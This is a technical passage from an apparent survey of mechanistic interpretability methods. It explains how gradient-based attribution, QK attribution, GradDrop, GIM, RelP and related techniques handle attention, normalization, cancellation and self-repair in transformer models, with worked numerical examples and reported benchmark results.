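Here aᵢ and uᵢ are the activation and direction of feature i at the query position, and bⱼ and vⱼ are those of feature j at the key position. Each term belongs to one pair of features, and the terms add up exactly to the score. This decomposition is called QK attribution. With 100 active features at each position, a single head has 10,000 feature pairs for every pair of tokens.

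The analyst also has to know which heads to examine. A transcoder edge can pass through a chain of heads in several layers, and the number of possible chains grows exponentially with the distance between the features. Kamath and colleagues avoid this growth by putting autoencoder features on the residual stream at every layer, so that an edge spans only one layer and passes through at most one head at a time. Each head's share of the edge, its "head loading", is then easy to compute. However, edges through the MLPs are no longer linear, and transcoders were used to keep them linear.

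Researchers found that the model completes the "Aunt Sally" prompt in two steps. At the first "Sally", heads attend to the preceding "Aunt" and copy over the information that this is an aunt's name. At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts or uncles in particular. To test this, the researchers removed the "name of aunt/uncle" features from only the keys of the relevant heads, which were 3–10% of all heads. The model stopped answering "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names. When the researchers also froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they could get the same effect by changing fewer than half as many heads, probably because other heads otherwise compensate.

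A frozen graph can also be misleading about why two answers differ. Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. In both graphs, the features that lead to the answer get strong input from broadly similar features on the word "banana", so the inputs don't explain the different answers. The difference is in which heads carry the edge. One group of heads attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and another group does so when it doesn't. Changing "yellow" to "red" in the queries of these heads was enough to turn the "Yes" into a "No".

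These interventions are good evidence for the individual mechanisms, but Kamath and colleagues present only a few case studies and don't measure how often the method works. The method explains attention scores, but the softmax makes the attention on each position depend on the scores of all the others. A token may get most of the attention because the alternatives had low scores, and finding that out still takes manual inspection. Some architectures also add position information inside the attention layer, where residual stream features don't capture it.

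### Recomputing the softmax

If the attention pattern is left unfrozen, the gradient can pass through it but may still greatly underestimate the effect of removing a feature. In the example with f, the ordinary gradient gives an estimate of −0.21, which has the right sign but is too small. If the feature adds 10f to the score instead of 2f, the first token's weight is 0.99995 and the softmax is almost flat, so the gradient estimate is −0.0005, while the true change is −0.5.

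Kramár and colleagues correct for this by recomputing the softmax, as in the third section, and using the gradient only from the attention weights onwards. They call this the QK fix. Here the first weight falls by 0.5 and its gradient is 1, while the second weight's gradient is 0, so the estimate is −0.5, which is correct.

Correcting keys in the straightforward way takes time proportional to the cube of the prompt length, because changing one key affects the attention weights of every later query. Kramár and colleagues found a quadratic-time method, so correcting all queries and keys takes less compute than two forward passes.

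A test of the QK fix used Pythia-12B and a prompt in which the model has to name Barcelona's country. The test compared two rankings of the attention nodes, one by estimated effect and one by the effect of a real patch. Ordinary attribution patching ranked many important queries and keys far too low, often those whose patches changed the attention weights a lot. The QK fix corrected most of these errors, and GradDrop contributed less.

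The fix changes only the scores of the queries and keys. The gradient at an earlier feature still passes through the flat softmax, so a feature that controls a saturated head can get a score near zero.

### Training the model to attend to fewer tokens

In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) change the model instead of the method. They add an on/off gate to every attention weight and continue training with a penalty on the expected number of open gates. Training automatically adjusts the penalty to keep the prediction loss near a chosen target.

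GPT-2 used 0.22% of its attention connections and OLMo-7B used 0.44%. Both models stayed within 0.01 of their target losses, which were 3.50 for GPT-2 (originally 3.48) and 2.29 for OLMo (originally 2.25). On a task of copying a sequence of letters, 9 heads were enough to explain 90% of the sparse GPT-2's behaviour, while the original needed 61. Across all the tasks, the sparse models' circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads.

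Draye and colleagues then trained cross-layer transcoders on both versions of GPT-2 and measured how much of each edge passes through a given head. They did this by subtracting a cut gradient, as in the second section:

share of head h = edge weight − edge weight with h also cut

Accounting for 90% of an edge required 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of query and key positions in the sparse model. Closed gates contribute exactly zero, so computing each graph took minutes instead of hours.

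In the sparse model's graph for "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads carried 80% of the influence from the "large" features to the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the original model. With only five heads to examine, the researchers could study what determined their attention, and they found that features for "opposite" and "large" shaped the keys. This agrees with what Kamath and colleagues found for a similar French prompt in Haiku.

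The sparse model behaves much like the original, but the extra training may have changed how it solves a task. An analyst who wants to explain the original would have to check whether it uses the same mechanism.

### Why an open route can be counted twice

Attention also multiplies queries by keys and attention weights by values. As with the products in Llama's MLPs, an ordinary gradient counts a feature's effect twice if the feature influences both factors.

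The simplest case is y = a · m with m = a. Patching a from 1 to 0 changes y from 1 to 0, so the true change is −1. The following code computes the gradient in three ways.

```python
import torch

a = torch.tensor(1.0, requires_grad=True)
m = a
versions = {
    "open": a * m,
    "cut": a * m.detach(),
    "halved": 0.5 * (a * m) + 0.5 * (a * m).detach(),
}
for name, y in versions.items():
    grad, = torch.autograd.grad(y, a)
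    print(name, y.item(), grad.item())
```

The value of y is 1 in all three versions, and the gradients are 2, 1 and 1. With the route through m open, the estimate is −2, twice the true change. With m cut, the estimate is −1, which is the direct effect and happens to equal the total effect. The indirect effect, with a held at 1 and m set to 0, is also −1. Either change alone is enough to bring y to zero, so adding the two effects counts the same decrease twice.

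Halving the gradient at the product, as Arora and colleagues do in MLPs, gives −1 without cutting the gradient path. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025) applies this halving wherever a transformer multiplies two computed quantities: queries and keys, attention weights and values, and the two factors in a gated MLP.

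Halving is correct here only because the patch goes to zero. If a goes from 1 to 0.5, y falls by 0.75, while the ordinary gradient gives an estimate of 1 and the halved gradient gives 0.5. Halving also requires the patched component to influence both factors equally. If m were a constant 1, the ordinary gradient would be right and halving would give only half the effect. Edin and colleagues acknowledge that the correction is too coarse for a component that contributes more to the query than to the key.

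### Gradients for several changes at once

GIM (Gradient Interaction Modifications), by Edin and colleagues, combines halving with two other changes to the backward pass. It treats normalization denominators as constants and changes how gradients pass through the softmax.

Suppose a head gives two tokens weights of 0.5 each and a third a weight of 0, and the values are 1, 1 and 0. Removing either of the first two tokens leaves the output at 1, because all the attention moves to the other one. Removing both shifts the attention to the third token and the output falls to 0. Edin and colleagues call this attention self-repair. For a score s_j with attention weight A_j, they derive the gradient

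∂z/∂s_j = A_j Σₖ A_k (g_j − g_k)

where z is the model's output and g_k is its gradient at the weight of token k. If all the tokens with substantial weights have the same g, the differences between them are zero and very little gradient remains.

GIM therefore computes the softmax at a higher temperature during the backward pass, which makes the weights more even, and leaves the forward pass unchanged. If the weights are 0.495, 0.495 and 0.01, the gradient at the first score is 0.495 · 0.01, or about 0.005. At a temperature of 2, the weights become roughly 0.47, 0.47 and 0.07, and the same product is about 0.03. Differentiating the softmax at this temperature also divides the gradient by 2, to about 0.015, which is still about three times the original.

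This technique estimates what would happen if several attention scores changed together. Edin and colleagues say that whether this is the right estimate depends on the causal question. If a patch would change only one score, the ordinary gradient is the better estimate, because the output would hardly change. Edin and colleagues chose the technique by trial and error and set the temperature using two datasets on one model.

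GIM was evaluated on the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which tests a circuit by replacing all activations outside it with those from another prompt. The benchmark's CPR score averages the share of the model's performance that circuits of different sizes recover. The table shows the average scores over 11 combinations of task and model.

| Method | Average CPR |
|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.27 |
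| Edge attribution patching | 0.93 |
| The same with gradients averaged over several inputs | 1.56 |
| GIM | 2.13 |

GIM was clearly ahead on CPR, but a CPR above 1 means that the circuits score higher than the full model, which can happen if they leave out components that work against the answer. On the benchmark's other score, which measures how far a circuit's behaviour is from the model's, GIM was only about as good as the version with averaged gradients. The results therefore support using GIM to find components that promote an answer more than to reproduce what the model does.

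GIM also scored higher than real single-edge patches in two of the three cases with results for both. This can happen because the benchmark removes many edges at once, and the effects of removing edges one at a time don't predict the combined effect well.

To find out which change helps most, Edin and colleagues removed them one at a time on a task that needs less compute: scoring the words of a prompt and measuring how much the prediction drops without the highest-scoring words. For Gemma-2 2B on yes/no questions, the drop was 0.59 with all three changes, 0.53 without the softmax change, 0.37 without the fixed denominators and 0.09 without the halving. The softmax change also mattered least in most of the other comparisons.

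### What a fixed denominator leaves out

Layer normalization subtracts the mean of the residual stream's entries and divides by their standard deviation, which depends on every component that wrote to the stream. *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) explains that holding the standard deviation fixed lets the analyst normalize each component's output separately, and the results still add up to the correct total.

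Suppose the stream is (3, 4), the sum of one component's output, (3, 0), and another's, (0, 4). A simplified normalization divides the stream by its length, 5. A later feature reads the first entry, so it receives 0.6. With the denominator fixed at 5, the first component contributes 0.6 and the second contributes nothing. But removing the second component leaves a stream of (3, 0), whose length is 3, so the feature then receives 1.

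| Patch | True change | Estimate with fixed denominator | Estimate with ordinary gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| remove (3, 0) | −0.6 | −0.6 | −0.38 |
| remove (0, 4) | 0.4 | 0 | 0.38 |
| replace the stream with (−3, −4) | −1.2 | −1.2 | 0 |

The ordinary gradient is much better in the second row and much worse in the third. Changing a vector along its own direction doesn't alter its normalized value until it passes zero, so the gradient in that direction is zero. The fixed denominator is exact when the patched stream has the same norm as the original, so it could suit patches that swap in a whole residual stream from a similar prompt better than patches that remove components.

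In *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) measured the error in direct logit attribution, which holds the last normalization's denominator fixed, for each attention head in GPT-2 Small. To find a head's true effect, they subtracted its output from the final residual stream, recomputed the last normalization, and measured the change in the correct token's logit. Over 1,000 text sequences, the average error was 49% of the average size of the true effect, with a 95% confidence interval of 30% to 66%. So a direct effect can be exact for the linearized model but far off for the real one. This figure covers only the last normalization, and earlier ones may behave differently.

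They also fine-tuned GPT-2 models to work without this nonlinearity by replacing the standard deviations with constants, one normalization at a time. In the resulting GPT-2 Small, the error was necessarily zero. However, attribution patching on the residual stream was no more accurate than before, which surprised them because researchers had often blamed normalization for its errors. Other nonlinearities, such as the softmax and the MLPs, therefore probably matter more for estimates of total effects, at least on the name-completion task they used.

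Some neurons affect the output mainly by changing the normalization denominator. GPT-2's "confidence neurons", in the last MLP layer, have large output weights but affect all logits about equally. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so these neurons seem to do almost nothing when the denominator is fixed. In the real model, they increase the length of the residual stream, so normalization shrinks everything else and the prediction becomes less confident. Baroni and colleagues replaced the activations of three such neurons in GPT-2 Medium with their averages. This changed the original model's loss but had no effect in the version without normalization.

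### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method for explaining neural networks, uses many of the same detaches. It distributes the output's value backwards over the inputs of each layer in proportion to their contributions, aiming to keep the total the same at every layer. In the product example, y is 1 but the ordinary gradient times the activation is 2, so the total isn't preserved. Halving the gradient brings the total back to 1.

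Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, use this for patching. Relevance patching, or RelP, multiplies the change in activation by a coefficient from relevance propagation instead of the gradient. For the nonlinear parts of a transformer, they get the coefficients by rewriting the forward pass with stop-gradients (sg):

| Part of the model | Rewritten forward pass |
|---|---|
| Layer normalization | (x − mean) / sg(standard deviation) |
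| Attention | sum of sg(attention weight) · value |
| Activation function x · Φ(x) | x · sg(Φ(x)) |
| Product of x and g | 0.5 · x · g + 0.5 · sg(x · g) |

The third row is the same kind of replaced slope as in the second section. RelP needs no more passes than attribution patching.

Jafari and colleagues compared attribution patching and RelP with real patches on 100 pairs of name-completion prompts in eight models. For the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the real effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. RelP also did better on the residual stream, but the improvement for attention outputs was smaller. A real patch lets later heads change where they attend, and RelP misses this because it holds their attention patterns fixed. A high correlation also doesn't mean that the scores are the right size, since doubling them all would leave it unchanged.

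In a second test, on subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, RelP found feature circuits about as good as those found by averaging gradients over ten points, and it used much less computation.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) gives a reason to be cautious about using RelP on other tasks. It applies RelP and a version of edge attribution patching that averages gradients to six tasks in five models. The two methods' scores for heads and MLPs had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. Each method's circuit for a task consisted of the components it ranked in the top 10% for at least half the prompts. The two methods' circuits for the same task shared 23% of their combined components, while the averaged-gradient circuits for two different tasks shared 56%. Both methods are supposed to approximate the same patches, so they can't both be accurate here.

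## When do direct and indirect effects cancel?

In the example network, node a raises the output by 1 directly, but B and C together subtract 0.7, which leaves a total effect of 0.3. If B's slope were −1 instead of −0.8, they would subtract the full 1. The uncut gradient at a would then be zero, while the fully cut gradient would still be 1. Both gradients would be correct, but an analyst who searches for important nodes with uncut gradients can miss one whose effects nearly cancel, and one who cuts every later component can credit a node whose direct effect those components cancel.

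### Why near-cancellation hides a node

If a node's direct and indirect effects cancel, its total effect is small and a small score is correct. But when they nearly cancel, a small error in the linear estimate of one effect can cause a large relative error in the total. Suppose a node has a direct effect of 1 and an indirect effect of −0.9, for a total of 0.1. If the gradient overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 10%, it gives −0.99, and the estimated total is 0.01, which is 90% too low.

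Kramár and colleagues identify cancellation between direct and indirect effects as one of the two main ways attribution patching misses important nodes. The other is the flat softmax described in the previous section. Missed nodes matter more to them than overrated ones because they use the scores to choose which nodes to actually patch. Patching a node shows whether it was overrated, but nobody patches a node with a score near zero.

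Their remedy is GradDrop, the method from the second section that cuts a different layer in each backward pass. For a model with L layers, the score is

GradDrop = 1/(L − 1) · Σ_ℓ |(gradient with layer ℓ cut) · (a′ − a)|

If a, B and C in the example network each count as a layer, the gradient is 0 with a's own layer cut, 1.5 with B cut and 0.2 with C cut. GradDrop's score per unit of change is then (0 + 1.5 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.85, compared with 0.3 for the uncut gradient. When B's slope is −1, GradDrop's score is 0.75 and the uncut gradient is 0.

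The absolute values keep the L estimates from cancelling one another, but the result is only useful for ranking nodes because it no longer estimates any particular effect. Here, 0.85 is neither the total effect of a (0.3) nor its direct effect (1).

The correction gets weaker in deep models. Cutting a layer that a node doesn't affect leaves the estimate unchanged, so most terms in the average equal the uncut score. Suppose the node with the estimate of 0.01 is in a 36-layer model and its whole indirect effect passes through one layer. Cutting that layer gives 1, cutting the node's own layer gives 0, and cutting each of the other 34 gives 0.01. The average is about 0.04, which is less than half the true effect but four times the uncut score, and that may be enough to move the node up the ranking.

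Cutting one layer at a time can also miss cancellation. Suppose B writes −a, and C writes the negative of whatever it reads. With nothing cut, B cancels a, so C reads and writes zero. If only B is cut, C cancels a instead, and if only C is cut, B still cancels it. All the estimates are therefore zero, although the gradient with both layers cut is 1. Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that single-layer cuts could miss a cancellation, but consider it unlikely.

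### The direct-effect ratio

To check whether cancellation explained the nodes that GradDrop recovered, Kramár and colleagues divided the size of each node's direct effect by that of its total effect. Node a in the example network has a ratio of 1/0.3, or about 3.3. A ratio above 1 means that the node's combined indirect effect through later components has the opposite sign to its direct effect.

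They tested this on the neurons of Pythia-12B, with the prompt in which the model names Barcelona's country. The three neurons that ordinary attribution patching had missed most badly, and whose ranks GradDrop greatly improved, had ratios of 5.35, 12.2 and 0. The median was 0.77 among neurons with any direct effect. The neurons with ratios of 5.35 and 12.2 fit the explanation well. If the total effect had the same sign as the direct effect, a ratio of 12.2 means that later components offset about 92% of the neuron's direct effect.

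Direct and indirect effects can't have cancelled for the neuron with a ratio of 0, because it had no direct effect. Kramár and colleagues don't explain why GradDrop helped there. One possibility is that two indirect routes cancelled each other. If one later layer passes on +1 and another −0.95, they nearly cancel, and cutting either one leaves a large effect. The direct-effect ratio is still zero, so it can reveal only cancellation that involves the direct route. This evidence comes from three neurons on one pair of prompts.

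Kramár and colleagues found that GradDrop helped less when they averaged over many prompts, using 120 pairs of name-completion prompts and a set of prompts that call for "a" or "an". Whether a node's direct and indirect effects cancel tends to depend on the prompt pair, so a node that gets a tiny score on one pair can get a normal score on another. They recommend GradDrop for single prompt pairs, but not for a whole set of prompts, where the extra backward passes add little benefit.

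### Credit for output that later heads erase

The opposite mistake comes from treating a direct effect as a measure of importance. Direct logit attribution, described in the second section, is equivalent to cutting every later component, so it doesn't measure whether those components remove a vector from the residual stream.

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a head whose output mostly doesn't survive. They studied GELU-4L, a small model with four layers, and measured how much of a head's output b remains in the stream r with the ratio

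(r · b) / (b · b)

which is 1 if the output is fully present and 0 if it is gone. For one head in the first layer, L0H2, the ratio stayed near 1 until the end of the second layer. After the attention heads of the third layer it was 0.12. Six of the eight heads in that layer wrote in the opposite direction, and together they typically removed about 91% of L0H2's output.

The researchers tested whether these six heads were responding to L0H2 by subtracting its output from their value inputs. The ratio then stayed at 0.91, so most of the erasure depended on L0H2's output.

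They then constructed four prompts on which direct logit attribution is misleading. After "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", the model prefers "bottom" to "top" by 1.07 logits, and direct logit attribution gives L0H2 substantial credit. But when the researchers replaced the heads' inputs with unrelated text, L0H2's credit hardly changed, while that of the other high-scoring heads changed greatly. L0H2 pushes towards "bottom" whatever the prompt is about, so it can't be how the model works out the answer.

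The direct logit attribution scores are correct here. The six erasing heads get negative scores, which offset about 61% of L0H2's score on average in a sample of ordinary text. The scores add up to the right total, but they mislead an analyst who looks only at the highest-scoring heads. Janiak and colleagues chose the four prompts to produce this error and studied one head in a very small model, so we can't infer from the example how common the problem is. They recommend using activation patching alongside direct logit attribution, and varying the correct answer between prompts so that a constant contribution like this one averages out.

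### Self-repair

The same discrepancy appears when an experimenter removes a component from the real model. The output often changes by less than the component's direct effect, because later components change what they write. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) traces the discovery of this self-repair to Wang and colleagues' 2022 work on the name-completion task in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues removed the name movers, which are the heads that copy the right name into the prediction. Other heads, which they called backup name movers, then did part of the copying.

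Backup heads are hard to find in an intact model. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked GPT-2 small's heads, apart from the three main name movers, by the effect of removing each one alone. This ranking placed a known backup head above a randomly chosen other head only 60% of the time (chance is 50%). Ranking the heads by how much their importance grew after removing the three name movers raised this to 94%.

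In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found self-repair in a much larger model, a 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla. They used 1,209 prompts about facts, such as which sport an athlete plays. For each prompt, they replaced one whole layer's output at the last token with its output on other prompts. They compared each later layer's direct effect on the top-ranked token before and after the change.

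"The Hydra Effect" found that, on most prompts and in most layers, ablating a layer did less damage than the loss of its direct effect alone would have done. The researchers had expected at least as much damage, because an ablation could also disrupt later layers. In their examples, removing one attention layer made a later attention layer contribute more, which they named the Hydra effect. Late MLPs, which normally lower the score of the top-ranked token, also lowered it less. At the middle layers, where the compensation was strongest, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

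This Chinchilla model learned backups even though DeepMind trained it without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Dropout therefore can't be necessary for learning backups, though Wang and colleagues had suggested it as the cause.

### Erasers and backups

McGrath and colleagues point out that two mechanisms can make an ablation look harmless. An eraser removes part of what the node wrote, and stops when there is nothing to remove. A backup does nothing until the node fails, and then supplies what is missing. The two affect gradients differently. For example, let y = a + f(a), where f(a) = −0.7a for the eraser and f(a) = max(0, 1 − 2a) for the backup, and patch a from 1 to 0.

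| Mechanism | Output before | Output after | True change | Uncut estimate | Fully cut estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eraser | 0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | −0.3 | −1 |
| Backup | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

The uncut gradient accounts for the eraser correctly because the eraser is already active on the clean run. It misses the backup because at a = 1 the backup is off and its slope is zero. GradDrop doesn't help, since cutting the gradient through a component with zero slope changes nothing.

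Some of what looks like backup behaviour in GPT-2 small is reduced erasure. In 2023, McDougall and colleagues described a head that lowers the score of whatever token the model is currently predicting, a behaviour they called copy suppression. When the name movers are removed, the model predicts the right name less strongly, so the head suppresses it less.

*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) measured how much each mechanism contributes in the larger GPT-2 XL after setting the outputs of retrieval heads (heads that fetch information from earlier in the prompt) to zero. With ten heads removed, the model recovered 0.97 logits, of which 0.51 came from the combined response of all later heads and MLPs except the copy-suppression heads. With twenty or more removed, this response was at least twice as large as the effect of reduced copy suppression. Because it combines so many components, some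 of it may also be erasure.

### How much of the repair comes from normalization?

Rushing and Nanda looked at single heads on ordinary text instead of whole layers on one task. They replaced a head's output with its output on unrelated text and defined

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head has a direct effect of 0.5 and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in Pythia-1B showed self-repair on a million tokens of its training data, and so did many heads in models from other families. Self-repair was incomplete on average and varied a lot from token to token, even for the same head. On some tokens it exceeded the head's direct effect, so the model did better without the head.

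Some of this repair involved no later head or MLP at all. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, because the head's output tends to point in a similar direction to the rest. The final normalization then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges everything that remains. With S and S′ for the denominator before and after, the change in the logit when nothing else responds is

(S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · (change in direct effect)

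Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.3 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The 2% change in the denominator offsets more than half of the head's direct effect because it applies to the whole logit.

One head in Pythia-160M was tested on the tokens where its direct effect was largest. S/S′ was above 1 in 91% of cases when the head's output was replaced with one from other text, and in every case when it was replaced with zero. Zeroing a head can therefore cause more repair than swapping in a realistic output.

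Rushing and Nanda put the contribution of normalization at about 30%, but they are inconsistent about what it is a share of. The measurement they describe is a share of the head's direct effect, capped between 0 and 100% on each token, but elsewhere they call it a share of the self-repair. These can be very different. If a head's self-repair were half its direct effect, 30% of the direct effect would be 60% of the self-repair. They also say the figure is evidence that the mechanism exists and shouldn't be taken as a precise measurement.

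The rest of the compensation comes from later heads and MLPs, and a few neurons often account for much of the MLPs' share. In Llama-7B, where each MLP layer has 11,008 neurons, the most helpful neuron in the last layer made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases examined. Many of these neurons are erasers, whose negative contribution shrinks when the head is removed. The most helpful neurons vary between prompts. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten most helpful on more than 16% of the tokens.

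Rushing and Nanda think self-repair is less of a problem for finding circuits than for measuring effects. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so an important head can lose much of its measured effect and still stand out. Borderline components are more likely to be missed, since self-repair may hide some of them and not others.

### Does compensation also happen in the ordinary run?

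All these experiments damage the model and measure the effect. The compensation might be a response to the damage, or it might reflect a process that also occurs in the undamaged model. A gradient taken on the clean run can only include compensation that occurs without damage.

Rushing and Nanda give reasons to suspect the first. An ablation can produce combinations of activations that no text would produce and that models were not trained to handle. They initially assumed that self-repair was purposeful, but the repair by normalization turned out to be a side effect of how the ablation changes the length of the stream. They warn that other cases of self-repair may also be side effects.

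Rushing and Nanda also discuss a more speculative explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis, in which each layer refines the prediction in the residual stream. A later head would then do a task only if no earlier head had done it. In support of this, GPT-2 small's backup heads started copying names when the researchers let them read the stream that the main name movers read, and they sometimes copy names in ordinary text. On this account, the backups are a normal part of the model that is inactive on the prompts researchers studied. But Rushing and Nanda also note evidence against the hypothesis, such as the apparent lack of backups for induction heads.

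Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensation is there all along. They had four models judge whether statements were true or false, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. Instead of removing these core neurons, they changed their activations in steps. A dose of λ = 1 is the clean activation, λ = −1 is the activation on a matching statement of the opposite kind, and λ = 0 is halfway between. At each dose they measured how much a later component contributed to the verdict, and found that it followed a straight line:

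contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part of the component's contribution that doesn't depend on the core neurons. If γ is negative, the component counteracts those neurons, and its contribution rises as their signal weakens.

A component whose direct and indirect effects cancel can look exactly like a backup. Suppose own is 0.5 and γ is −0.5. The component contributes nothing on the clean run and 0.5 when λ is 0, so an experimenter who compares only these two runs would conclude that it switched on. Intermediate values of λ distinguish the two cases, because the contribution of a backup with a threshold would stay flat at first and then rise.

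Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines to results at three doses and used them to predict results at two others, typically to within 9% of each component's range. Of the 81 later components they tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those counteracted the core neurons. The final normalization explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked. Rushing and Nanda's figure was far higher, but they used a different task and measure. In GPT-2 small's name-completion circuit, seven of the ten heads Ahmad and colleagues could test followed the same linear pattern, and all seven counteracted the heads before them.

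If this is right, the compensation already has a nonzero slope on the clean run, and the uncut gradient includes it. A strongly opposed node's small score would then accurately reflect its total effect, and hidden backups would be less of a concern. But Ahmad and colleagues selected components whose output weights favour or suppress words for "true" and "false", so the 52 out of 68 isn't a figure for the whole model. The response is also linear only between λ = 1 and λ = −1, and levels off beyond that. Their four models all date from 2024, and newer ones could behave differently.

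Runs without any intervention also show evidence of opposition. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) compared what neighbouring layers add to the residual stream on about 100,000 tokens. In five of seven model families, including Llama 3 and Gemma, a layer's output tended to point partly against the previous layer's output, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. Layers further apart didn't show this pattern.

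To find out whether the later layer was responding to the earlier one, they scaled the earlier layer's output up and down. The opposition grew and shrank almost in proportion. They also examined the later layer's Jacobian, J, along the fifty directions in which the earlier layer's output was strongest, which together held only a little over 15% of that output's variance. Many of these directions had a value near −1, so the later layer removes whatever arrives along them. For these directions, the bracket I + J in the product from the second section is close to zero. A fully cut gradient replaces that bracket with I, and so credits the earlier layer with output that the later layer removes. Other directions had values around 0.5, so the later layer strengthens part of what it receives.

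When Patrawala and colleagues removed the earlier layer's output entirely, the next layer often wrote in the direction of the missing output, especially early in the model. This fits earlier findings on self-repair, but they caution that it may come from self-repair mechanisms unrelated to the correction they describe. They also note that removing the output puts the model in a state that never occurs in normal use. Their correction mechanism can't explain all the self-repair that others have found, because it was absent from GPT-2, the model in which researchers first discovered backup heads.

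## How does the choice of candidates change what looks direct?

We could see that B works against a in the example network because both were nodes of the graph. Every practical graph leaves some components out, and an effect is direct only relative to the list of nodes. Node a scores 1 with no candidates, 1.5 if C is the only candidate, 0.2 if B is, and 0.3 if both are. All four scores are correct, but each applies to a network in which a different set of components stays at its clean values.

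### Cutting a component or leaving it open

An analyst can also leave a component off the list without cutting it, so that it has no node of its own but the gradient still passes through it. The table compares the two treatments. The values in the last column are calculated by multiplying the slopes along each route from a to the output and adding the products.

| Missing component | Treatment | Edge from a to the other component | Edge from a to the output | Sum over all routes |
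|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | cut | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| B | left open | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| C | cut | −0.8 | 1 | 0.2 |
| C | left open | −0.8 | 1.5 | 0.3 |

Cutting a component leaves the remaining edges with the same slopes as in the full graph, but the total then depends on the list of candidates. If the component is left open instead, the total is always 0.3, but the edges change because they include the missing routes.

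Cutting B can therefore hide influence, because a node that reaches the output only through B then gets a score of zero. If B is left open, the edge from a to the output is 0.2, which combines a direct effect of 1 with an effect of −0.8 through B and so makes the direct effect look weak. The edge from a to C shrinks from 0.5 to 0.1 for the same reason, and a threshold might then remove it.

Attribution graphs use both treatments. They cut gradients through the MLPs, whose work the transcoder features represent, and through the attention patterns, which set where each head attends. They leave open the paths that carry the information each head copies. The heads aren't nodes, so one edge can stand for many chains of heads. In a model with 12 heads per layer, a route across five attention layers can bypass each layer or go through one of its heads, which gives 13⁵ = 371,293 possible routes behind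 one edge, even ignoring token positions.

For example, when given the French for "The opposite of 'small' is", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "grand". The original attribution graph had edges from features for "small" to features for "large", as if one concept directly activated its opposite. Kamath and colleagues found that a limited group of attention heads carried these edges, and that "opposite" features at the query position helped determine where those heads attended. When they suppressed these features, the model began to predict "petit" and its synonyms.

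Readers can often tell from a published graph which treatment it uses. Only attention moves information between tokens, so if a graph has edges between features at different tokens but no attention nodes, those edges must pass through open heads. In the code, a component is open if it is neither a node nor detached. Readers can also check numerically by adding up all the routes, as in the table, and comparing the sum with the ordinary gradient, computed with the same quantities frozen as in the method. In the example, if B is not a node, a sum of 0.3 means B is open, and 1.5 means the analyst cut it.

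### Layers, heads, neurons and features

The size of the nodes also affects the results. If two heads in a layer have scores of 0.6 and −0.5, the whole layer scores only 0.1 and may fall below the threshold. Merging components from successive layers also hides the connections between them. If B and C form one node, its share of a's gradient is −0.7, and the route through B and then C is no longer visible.

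Smaller nodes avoid this, but their gradient estimates can be less reliable. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, scored nodes on the name-completion task in a Llama model with one billion parameters, kept 70% of them, and set the rest to zero. With gradients from a single point, the circuit's sufficiency score was 0.215 when the nodes were heads and MLPs, but −0.350 when they were neurons, meaning the behaviour had reversed. Averaging gradients over several points raised the scores to 0.35 and 0.24 respectively. These figures come from a single random seed.

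Learned features may give smaller circuits than neurons. On subject-verb agreement in Pythia-70M, Marks and colleagues needed fewer than 100 nodes to explain most of the model's performance, but about 1,500 neurons to explain half. They acknowledge the comparison isn't fair, because some of their nodes were error terms, which are whole vectors. Arora and colleagues, however, found neurons about as sparse as features. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) learns in a single optimization which nodes to keep at several levels, from whole components down to neurons, so researchers don't have to choose one size in advance.

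Selecting nodes also differs from selecting edges. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted circuits from five Pythia models for the task of copying a sequence of tokens. They tested the circuits with only the selected edges, and again with every outgoing edge of the nodes where those edges began. The extra edges raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Candidate sets raise the same problem, because the gradient flows along all of a candidate's edges, including those the analyst never examined.

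### Residual stream states and error terms

Making the residual stream itself a node changes the direct effects more, because every route passes through it. In the example network, C and the output both read h = a + B. If h is a node and we hold it at its clean value, changing a can't affect anything later. The direct effect of a on the output is then 0 instead of 1, although the network hasn't changed.

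A single node for the whole stream explains very little, so researchers divide the stream into features. Kamath and colleagues did this at every layer. They also tried replacing the attention layers with a kind of transcoder, and separately tried adding autoencoder features for the attention outputs alongside transcoder features. In both cases, errors accumulated across layers until error nodes dominated the attributions.

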